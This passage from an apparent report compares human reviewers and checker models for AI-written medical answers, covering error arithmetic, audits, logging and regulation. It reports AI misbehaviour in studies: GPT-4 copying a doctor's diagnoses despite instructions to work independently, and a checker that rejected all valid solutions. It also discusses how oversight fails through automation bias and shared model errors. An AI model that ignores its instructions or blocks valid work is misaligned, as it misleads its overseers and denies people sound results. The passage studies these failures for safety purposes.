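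With 30 harmful answers, the checker still flags 997 sound ones, so only about 2.5% of its flags are right. The reviewer spends 34 hours on the flagged answers, and catching one harmful answer takes her more than two hours of reading, up from 16 minutes. Because she would find nothing wrong in most flagged answers, she may also stop looking closely. If her catch rate on flagged answers fell to 40%, reading only those would release about 20 harmful answers, compared with 18 when she reads everything without flags.

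The checker's sensitivity has the largest effect. Fewer harmful answers are released when reviewers read only flagged answers than when they read unaided, provided that s × f is greater than u. With the rates in the example, this requires a sensitivity above 67%. MedVAL-4B exceeded that on its test texts, but in the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught only 26% of the errors in long answers, and the most sensitive checker, Mistral Small 3, caught 35%.

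A checker's sensitivity can also fall below 67% because of the kind of errors it faces. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on eight language models that judged clinical notes. The best model detected 51.3% of texts with a wrong statement, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a similar test with omissions, it detected 8.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. If four in five of the 300 harmful answers were wrong only because of an omission, a checker with those detection rates would catch about 51 of them, a sensitivity of 17%. A clinic whose reviewer read only the flagged answers would release about 270 harmful ones.

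The two-minute estimate is probably too low for anything longer than a short reply. If each answer takes 5.1 minutes, the time clinicians needed for a patient education text, reading every answer takes 850 hours a month and reading only the flagged ones takes 104. The ratio between the designs stays the same, but 850 hours a month is the work of about five full-time clinicians.

The count of 300 is itself uncertain, because clinicians often disagree about what is harmful. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians who judged single decisions by clinical AI systems had a kappa of only 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm. Agreement was no better among language models in a study by Nasser, cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, where models that scored the same material had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04. Another panel of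 clinicians might therefore count 200 or 400 harmful answers in the same 10,000. That would change every number in the table by the same proportion without changing the order of the designs, unless the panels also disagreed about which kinds of error matter.

### How long an answer waits

The hours in the table measure the reviewer's work, but the person who asked also waits for a reviewer to become free. That wait depends on how busy the reviewers are.

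Suppose the answers arrive at random during 22 working days of eight hours, or 176 hours a month, and that review times vary randomly around two minutes. If one reviewer is busy for a share ρ of her working time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

t × ρ / (1 − ρ).

For two reviewers who share a queue, it is

t × ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

Reading every answer takes 333 hours, so the clinic needs at least two reviewers. With two, each is busy 95% of the time, and an answer waits about 17 minutes on average before anyone opens it. A third reviewer would cut the wait to less than a minute. If a single reviewer reads only the flagged answers, she is busy 23% of the time, and a flagged answer waits about 36 seconds. The other 88% of answers don't wait for her.

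Few clinics would pay reviewers to stand by so that they can check answers quickly. If a doctor reviews answers between appointments, the wait could be hours, and a question sent at night may wait until morning. A doctor who needs to know a dose while the patient is in the room can use a checker model or check the answer herself.

### Whether the two checks miss the same answers

The figure of 129 for the last design depends on the assumption that the reviewer is as likely to catch a harmful answer the checker missed as any other harmful answer. But the 45 that the checker misses may also be harder than average for people to catch. For example, an answer that leaves out the need for urgent care contains little for either the reviewer or the checker to notice.

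If the reviewer catches only 10% of those 45, about 143 harmful answers remain. If she catches none, 147 remain, the same number as when she reads only the flagged answers, so her extra 292 hours of work don't reduce the total. She could miss this many of the 45 and still catch 40% of all harmful answers. If she caught 10% of the 45, for example, she would need to catch only about 45% of the harmful answers that the checker also catches.

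The flags could also cause overlap by changing how she reads. A reviewer who trusts the checker may skim the unflagged answers. If that lowers her catch rate on them to 10%, the result is again 143, even though the errors would not have been too hard for her to catch.

### Mistakes that language models share

If the checker is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions on many subjects. One, called Helm, has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

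When two models in Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about two percentage points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more, as two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. If a clinic replaces both its generator and its checker with more accurate models, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more.

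Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

These percentages don't give the share of errors that a checker would miss, because they cover only questions on which both models were wrong. To estimate how often a checker endorses the generator's mistake, one has to multiply two rates:

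share endorsed = (how often the checker is wrong when the generator is) × (how often they then agree).

Suppose that, on the questions the generator gets wrong, a weak checker is also wrong 50% of the time and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases. It would accept 25% of the generator's errors. A stronger checker that is wrong on 30% of these questions and gives the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases would accept 21%. The stronger checker misses fewer errors, even though a larger share of its mistakes match the generator's.

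Kim, Garg and their colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of models that were more accurate than the judge. These judges worked from memory, but even a checker that has to quote a drug label may share the generator's tendency to overlook a patient's age or kidney function.

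Newer evidence from outside medicine suggests that a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A clinic with several checker models could send an answer to a person whenever they disagree, instead of taking the majority verdict. That would catch far more errors than a vote, but weak models would also flag many sound answers.

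### A second model that revises the first

Wu and colleagues used the NOHARM cases to test whether a second model can make a first model's advice safer. They tried three arrangements of strong models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: a model revised its own advice, another model revised it, or a final model merged several independent answers. The score combined how much of the necessary care the advice covered with how well it avoided harmful steps, and gave severe harms the most weight.

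Teams did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. With the same final model and team size, scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when the final model reviewed another model's advice than when it reviewed its own. This fits the idea that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. The effect was small, and the choice of final model mattered more.

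The first version of the study, from late 2025, was more favorable to teams. The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models. But the researchers had tested only about 30 single models, out of 176 single models and teams in total, and the best five of a larger group tend to look better, partly by luck. The later finding that some teams do no better than a single model is a safer basis for planning.

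The second model in these tests rewrote the advice, so it could add a missing test or warning. This may make it a useful addition to a claim checker. But the scores don't show how often the second model made sound advice worse, and they can't be converted into a sensitivity for the worked example.

People and models seem to make partly different mistakes too. In the same study, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each and could consult GPT-5.4 on some of them. It often suggested appropriate steps that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. But people and models could still overlook the same errors when checking a plan, even if they forget different things when writing one.

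Any difference between the reviewer and the checker model helps only if one does not simply follow the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. The doctor either saw the model's analysis before giving her own or gave hers first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first, and 48% of the time when it had already received her answers. The model evidently followed her despite the instruction to work independently. A clinic that wants an independent check should keep the reviewer's opinion out of the checker's input.

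It is less clear whether the reviewer should form her own opinion before she sees the checker's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the model's opinion first. But GPT-4 alone scored 87% on these cases, so following it usually helped. Following a checker whose flags are right one time in five would do more harm.

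The worked example also leaves out the risk that a second opinion makes an answer worse. In this trial, doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's second opinion, but fell in 12. A reviewer who sees a false alarm may also change a sound answer for the worse. If that happened with only 5% of the 970 false alarms, about 48 sound answers would become worse, and some of the changes could be harmful.

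### People and models checking the same texts

Several studies have had people and models look for errors in the same texts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the worked example. The researchers built a checker for draft replies at Stanford and had a physician review 100 of the same drafts with the patient's record at hand. The basic version received the patient's message, the draft and details from the record. An enhanced version also received up to five similar messages with the replies clinicians had sent.

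The physician found errors in 57 of the drafts, the basic checker in 43 and the enhanced checker in 36. The enhanced checker therefore passed at least 21 drafts that the physician faulted. But when it named a broad type of error, the physician had recorded the same type 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the basic checker.

This comparison can't show whether the physician or the checker was better at finding errors, because the physician's labels were treated as correct. Any error that the physician overlooked and the checker found counted as a false alarm. The physician was also labelling drafts for a study rather than working through an inbox between appointments.

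*One note in three* (2026), a company's preprint on AI tools that write clinical notes, suggests the opposite. Bergman and colleagues found that unaided clinicians saw an error in 6.2% of notes, while the company's automated reviewer reported one in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. The company has an interest in the first explanation.

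Two other studies suggest that people and models find some of the same cases hard. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers manipulated a medical model, and in one test they tried to make it leave a disease out of its answers. Two physicians and an automated judge read 234 of the model's answers, and all three flagged almost none of those from that test. If such omissions are common, a human reviewer added to a checker will catch few of them, because the text contains no sign that anything is missing.

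*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) compared the combined verdict of three models with a clinician's verdict on the same patient cases. The two matched in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where one model disagreed with the other two. Pairs of clinicians also agreed less on the cases that divided the models. The clinicians judged from evidence the models had selected, which may have made their verdicts more likely to match the models'.

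People are better at catching other errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared models with physicians on clinical notes that contained errors. The physicians consistently flagged subtle breaks in cause and effect that models often missed, such as a treatment that did not fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. The nitrofurantoin order is a similar error because the drug doesn't fit the patient's kidney result, so a reviewer who opens the record might well catch it after a checker has missed it.

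Radiology studies have also compared models directly with people. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tested eight models and compared the best two with human readers on the same reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a model found a high share of the errors and worked much faster than radiologists of varying seniority. But both studies used hospital radiology reports, where errors such as a swapped left and right or an impossible measurement may be easier for a model to find than bad advice in a medical answer.

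The published figures don't yet show what share of a checker's misses a working reviewer would catch in a generator's ordinary answers, and the last design depends on that share. To measure it, a clinic would have to give the checker and the reviewer the same answers and have a separate panel decide which were harmful. With the rates in the example, 60 misses by the checker would be enough to estimate the share to within about 12 points either way. To get 60 misses, the panel would have to find 400 harmful answers, which would mean reading about 13,300 answers. Planting known errors would take less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

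### Delay, cost, rare questions, patient context and explanations

The designs differ in more than error counts and hours. The table compares a reviewer alone, a checker alone, and a reviewer who reads only flagged answers. Entries marked "judgement" are estimates or inferences, not direct measurements. The costs are based on $120 per hour of reviewer time.

| | Reviewer alone | Checker alone | Reviewer reads only flagged answers |
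|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5.1 minutes to review a text in *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, plus the wait for a reviewer | Under 7 seconds per report in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* | Judgement: seconds for most answers, minutes to hours for flagged ones |
| Cost per answer | Judgement: $4 for two minutes | $0.00035 to $0.00347 in model fees per report in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* | Judgement: about $0.49 on average |
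| Rare questions | Judgement: good if the reviewer is a specialist in the field, otherwise poor | No evidence for 8% to 26% of claims in the tests by Huang and colleagues, depending on the search program | Judgement: good only if uncovered claims count as flags and a specialist reads them |
| Patient context | The physician had the available record in the study by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues | The checker had the last note and earlier messages in the same study | Judgement: the reviewer can add what she knows only to flagged answers |
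| Explanation | Judgement: she can answer questions, but a bare approval gives no reasons | Radiologists rated the explanations favourably in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* | Judgement: the checker's reasons help if they are right and mislead if they are wrong |

The model fees cover a single pass over one report. A checker that judges 51 claims separately could cost up to 51 times as much, or about 18 cents, if each judgement costs as much as one report. That is still far less than the cost of two minutes of a clinician's time. The fees exclude the cost of building the checker, keeping its knowledge base current and paying clinicians to test it. A small clinic would have to spread these costs over few answers.

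Better search can make a checker's coverage look better than it is. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the share of claims left without evidence ranged from 26% with the weakest search program to 8% with the best. The share judged "supported" was 65% with the weakest program and 78% with the best, while the share judged contradicted rose only from 5% to 7%. The answers were about mental health and prenatal care, which have a large medical literature, so a checker would probably find less evidence on a rare disease.

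A clinic could protect patients with rare conditions by sending a reviewer every answer that contains an uncovered claim. Even if only 8% of claims were uncovered, an answer with 51 claims would contain about four, so the reviewer would again have to read nearly every long answer unless the clinic limited the rule to claims that could cause harm.

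## Auditing the check after launch and assigning responsibility

In the worked example, we know that the checker misses 45 harmful answers a month only because the numbers are invented. A real clinic has to find its own figure by reading answers the checker did not flag, since those include the harmful ones it missed.

### Reading the answers that passed

The clinic can use the 1,225 flagged answers to work out how many of the checker's flags are right, but not to measure its sensitivity, because every error it missed is among the 8,775 answers that passed. If the checker missed 450 harmful answers instead of 45, its sensitivity would be 36% instead of 85%, and the flagged answers would be the same. Patients' complaints reveal a few of the missed errors, but a patient who gets worse after bad advice may blame the illness and not complain.

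The clinic therefore has to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 300 takes ten hours at two minutes each, and contains on average

300 × 45 / 8,775 ≈ 1.5

harmful answers. About one such sample in five contains none. If the auditors find two, the real number of missed answers could be anywhere from about 7 to 210 a month, which puts the checker's sensitivity between 55% and 97%. A year of monthly samples narrows this a good deal. If the auditors find 18 harmful answers among 3,600, the checker misses between 26 and 69 a month, a sensitivity of 79% to 91%, provided that nothing important changed during the year.

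Sometimes the auditors find nothing wrong. If a share p of the answers is harmful, the chance that n random answers are all sound is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is roughly

p = 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, if the clinic finds no harmful answers among 3,000, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, or nine of the 8,775. If it finds none among 300, it can only be that confident that the rate is below about 1%, or 88 answers, so a sample that small can't show that a checker is safe.

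These calculations hold only if the auditors recognise every harmful answer they read. If they catch only 40%, like the unaided reviewer in the example, they will find an average of 0.6 harmful answers in a sample of 300 instead of 1.5, and finding none in a sample of 3,000 will put the upper limit on the rate at 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Auditors therefore need more time than reviewers, access to the patient's record, and a list of what a good answer should contain, since many errors are omissions. The clinic should also hide the checker's verdicts from them and mix in some flagged answers, so that they don't assume every answer is sound.

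A clinic can find more errors in the same time by sampling risky answers more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged answers name a high-risk drug, and these include 30 of the 45 harmful answers. Reading 200 of the high-risk answers and 100 of the others would turn up about six harmful ones. To estimate the total, the clinic multiplies the share of harmful answers in each sample by the size of the group it came from, then adds the two results. One harmful answer among the 100 would add about 78 to the estimate, so the sample of the other answers shouldn't be too small.

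The auditors should also reread some flagged answers that the reviewer approved. In the example, she approves about 1,070 of them, and 102 of those, nearly one in ten, are harmful. Among the unflagged answers, one in 195 is harmful. Auditing the approved flagged answers is the fastest way for the clinic to learn how well its reviewer works.

### What to log

When an auditor finds a harmful answer, the clinic needs to know which part of the check failed. It can find out only if its software recorded each step at the time.

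| Record | What the clinic can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question and the patient data sent with it | Whether the kidney result was available |
| The answer as generated and as released | What the reviewer changed |
| The passages retrieved for each claim | Whether the search missed the relevant text |
| The verdict on each claim, and the threshold in force | Whether the checker misread a passage it had |
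| The versions of the generator, the checker and each source | Which other answers may have the same fault |
| The reviewer's name, reading time and reason for her decision | Whether anyone had a fair chance to catch the error |

*VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that judge the work of AI agents, requires every recorded decision to be linked to the version of the program that made it. It also requires a program to reach the same decision when it judges the same case again. A clinic can test its checker for this consistency by rerunning logged answers. If the verdict on an answer changes although the checker and the sources have not, the checker's output is partly random, and a dangerous answer may have passed by chance.

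The log contains health information, so the clinic has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

### Signs that the check is getting worse

An audit takes months to give a precise answer. The log can give earlier warnings, although each of them may have a harmless cause.

If reviewers start to edit fewer answers, the generator may have improved, or the reviewers may have come to trust it. The clinic can tell which by auditing approved answers. If edits have halved but the auditors still find as many errors as before, the reviewers are the likely cause. With 1,225 reviewed answers a month and an edit rate of 12%, a change of two percentage points from one month to the next could easily be chance.

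Reading times may also get shorter. A 250-word answer takes about a minute to read, so an approval after ten seconds suggests that the reviewer didn't read all of it. A long reading time doesn't show that she did, because she may have left the answer open while doing something else. The clinic should compare reading times for answers of similar length, since they will also fall if the generator starts writing shorter answers.

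If the checker starts labeling more claims "not covered", the clinic can look at which specialties the increase comes from. An increase in one specialty suggests that the sources don't cover new drugs or new kinds of question. A sudden increase in every specialty is more likely to come from a software fault, such as a search program that no longer reaches part of the knowledge base.

A fall in the share of flagged answers is harder to interpret, because either a better generator or a more lenient checker can cause it. To tell which, the clinic can give the checker the same set of labelled answers every month. Any change in the verdicts must then come from the checker or its sources.

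### Keeping the knowledge base current

Language models can easily give outdated advice because much of their training text is old, so a checker needs current sources to catch it. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested how often models choose drugs that regulators have since turned against, and whether looking up each drug at the time of the answer prevents those choices.

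Researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice questions using DrugBank, a database of medicines. In each question, the option that best fits the condition is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American label. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of its risks to the heart. Drugs with a boxed warning can remain on sale, and a doctor may have good reason to prescribe one, so some answers counted as unsafe may be defensible.

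The check has five agents, which are copies of one language model with different instructions. A router decides whether the question is medical, and a second agent handles only non-medical conversation. For medical questions, a clinical agent picks an option, and an extractor pulls out the names of the drug and the condition. An auditor then searches the web for official notices about the drug. If the auditor finds that the drug is banned or withdrawn, it sends the name back to the clinical agent, which has to choose another option or reply that none is safe. The system allows three retries.

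| Model | Unsafe answers without the check (of 103) | Unsafe answers with the check | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 102 | 39 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 101 | 40 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97 | 42 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 93 | 37 | 54 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 102 | 37 | 63 |

Osama and colleagues describe the result as a reduction of about 53%, but that figure matches only the smallest fall in percentage points. Relative to each model's starting rate, the reductions were 57% to 64%. Even with the check, every model gave an unsafe answer to more than a third of the questions. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones, which suggests that a more capable model would not fix the problem by itself.

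The study doesn't trace the remaining errors to a cause, but the design has an obvious gap. In the sample output, the auditor clears a safe drug on the grounds that it found no withdrawal. It would therefore also clear a withdrawn drug if its search missed the notice, which treats "not covered" as "supported". A safer auditor would clear a drug only after finding it on a current list of approved medicines. Between 14% and 26% of agent calls also failed to produce usable output, but these failures are probably not the main cause, because GPT-OSS 120B had the fewest of them and the most unsafe answers.

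Osama's team report no control questions with a safe correct answer, so their questions can't be used to measure how often the check rejects good drugs. A system that refused every question would have scored perfectly. Such controls matter because a check can reject valid answers, as *VerifierBench* shows. In one banking task, a program written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query. The model had never confirmed that its program would accept a complete valid solution.

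Osama's team also tried a few questions on commercial chatbots with web browsing switched on. ChatGPT-5.3 recommended a withdrawn drug although it had acknowledged the withdrawal in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac as an oral treatment, while noting that the drug is now mainly known in a different form. These are single examples from models that have since been replaced, so they give no error rate. A clinic could use a simple program to block any drug on an official list of withdrawn drugs, instead of relying on the generator to use what it finds. The list has to include the form of the drug and the country as well as the name. Otherwise, the program would either block the form of bromfenac still in use or allow the one that regulators withdrew.

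Someone at the clinic has to be responsible for each source. Drug withdrawals and safety notices need to reach the knowledge base within days, while a guideline that changes every few years can wait for a scheduled review. The clinic should keep old editions in an archive that the checker can't search but that an auditor can use to see what an earlier verdict relied on.

The log also helps the clinic find answers that were checked against an outdated source. Suppose the kidney function advice on the nitrofurantoin label changes on 1 March, and the clinic loads the new label on 1 June. For those three months, the checker approves answers against the old text. With source versions in the log, the clinic can list those answers, run them through the checker again and contact the patients whose treatment may need to change.

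### What American medical boards expect of physicians

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the federation represents 71 boards and its policy is nonbinding, but the boards have authority over physicians who use AI.

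FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results. A physician who follows a model's recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why. If nobody can explain how the model reached its output, the physician still has to offer a reasonable interpretation of it and explain why following or ignoring it was good care.

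Clicking "approve" without giving a reason would not meet this standard. For the nitrofurantoin order, the doctor would need to explain why the drug suits a 78-year-old woman, which might lead the doctor to look up the kidney result. But writing a reason for every answer takes time, and reviewers at a clinic that handles thousands of answers a month may copy reasons from one answer to the next.

The policy also says that hospitals should train physicians to use the tools the hospitals buy, show them reports on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. It says developers should design tools so that a medical board can audit them when judging whether a physician acted properly. The boards can't enforce these provisions against hospitals or developers because they regulate only physicians. Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that the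 guidance keeps responsibility on doctors even when their employer supplies the AI.

The 2024 policy assumes that a physician uses the tool, so it fits less well when a program acts with little supervision, as Utah's renewal program would in its later phases. FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations for such programs.

### When California patients must be told

California's AB 3030 applies to messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic, hospital or doctor's office produces with generative AI. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how the patient can reach a person. The bill (California Legislature, 2024) exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians.

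Review by a checker model doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the law requires a human provider. A clinic that releases unflagged replies without human review must therefore put the notice on each one that contains clinical information. To omit the notice, the clinic should be able to prove from its log who read the message.

The exemption depends on whether a provider reviewed the message, not on whether she caught its errors. A patient could receive any of the faulty drafts that Biro's physicians let through, and the law would not require a notice. Without one, the patient would have less reason to question the advice than if nobody had reviewed it. The exemption still makes some sense, because a clinician who edits and sends a reply adopts it as her own, and a notice on every message would soon lose its effect. The law would protect patients better if it also required clinics to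 measure how many errors their reviewers miss.

### Decision-support software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The FDA reissued the new version on 29 January.

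The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the law's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart monitor trace. It must use medical information about the patient or other medical sources, and it must give its recommendations to a health care professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

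Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition and counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against every such product. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA says automation bias increases under time pressure and leads to two kinds of error, following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A reviewer who skims unflagged answers risks the second kind.

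The new guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A tool that suggested nitrofurantoin to a doctor could be treated the same way.

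Some checkers probably qualify for the exemption too. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A program that flagged poor kidney function when a doctor ordered nitrofurantoin would work similarly. All of this software still has to meet the fourth condition.

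The FDA recommends that, to meet it, software identify its sources, for example with the date or version of a guideline, and describe in plain language how developers built and tested it. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data. For the original order, the screen would tell the doctor that no kidney result was available, which is probably the most useful thing it could show her.

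The guidance is nonbinding and addresses whether software counts as a device, not who pays for harm. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do, and a developer can meet that condition without measuring how many errors clinicians catch. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article therefore treats oversight as partly a matter of design, whereas the FSMB's policy concentrates on the physician's conduct.

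The article does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including many medical devices. They will cover a system already on the market when the rules start to apply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

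Many tools that answer medical questions may fall outside both lists. A chatbot sold for general use does not become a medical device just because a doctor asks it about a dose. The status of medical devices may also change, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed new rules for them that would amend Annex I.

### Whether physicians should be liable for errors that most of them miss

There are good reasons for the FSMB's position. The physician is usually the last person who can stop a harmful answer. She can examine the patient, read the record and refuse to use the model's text. An injured patient also needs someone who is clearly responsible for the harm. If the hospital, the developer of the generator and the developer of the checker share responsibility, each can blame the others. A reviewer who faces no consequences may also sign without reading, as some physicians did with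 their dictated notes.

The main objection to holding the doctor responsible is that careful, qualified people miss these errors. Negligence law generally compares a doctor with a reasonably careful colleague. Most of the physicians in Biro's study missed each planted error, so a doctor who missed one in practice could argue that her colleagues would have too. But a common mistake can still be careless. A doctor who sent the stomach virus advice to the child with ketoacidosis would have to answer for it if she had written it herself, and it's not obvious why she should be excused because a model wrote the first draft.

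The experiments can't show whether liability would make physicians catch more errors, because nobody in them faced a lawsuit. Real consequences might make reviewers read more closely. The junior clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, but the risk was to an imaginary patient, not to their own careers. Fear of liability could also lead doctors to reject sound advice or stop using a tool that helps their patients.

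Liability can also fall on someone with little power to prevent the error. The hospital decides how many messages a doctor has to review in an hour, whether the kidney result appears beside the draft, and which checker to buy. A developer can make one change that corrects a recurring error for every clinic using its model. If only the doctor is liable for a missed error, the hospital can save money by giving her less time to read. The FDA accepts that a clinician can't independently review a recommendation when she has to act at once. A doctor with 20 seconds for each message is in a similar position, even if none of the messages is urgent.

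A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to what each party could have prevented, and the log would provide much of the evidence for this. Suppose nitrofurantoin harms the woman with the bladder infection. If her kidney result was on the screen and the doctor had time to read it, the doctor should be responsible for approving the order. If the hospital's software never retrieved the result, or the hospital gave the doctor no time to read it, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. If the company that maintains the knowledge base had supplied an outdated label for months, it should bear some of the responsibility too.

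Such a division would make lawsuits slower and more expensive for the patient, who would have to obtain the log and show which party failed. The law could spare her this by letting her claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover part of it from the others. Medical boards can't impose this division because they can discipline only the physician among these parties.
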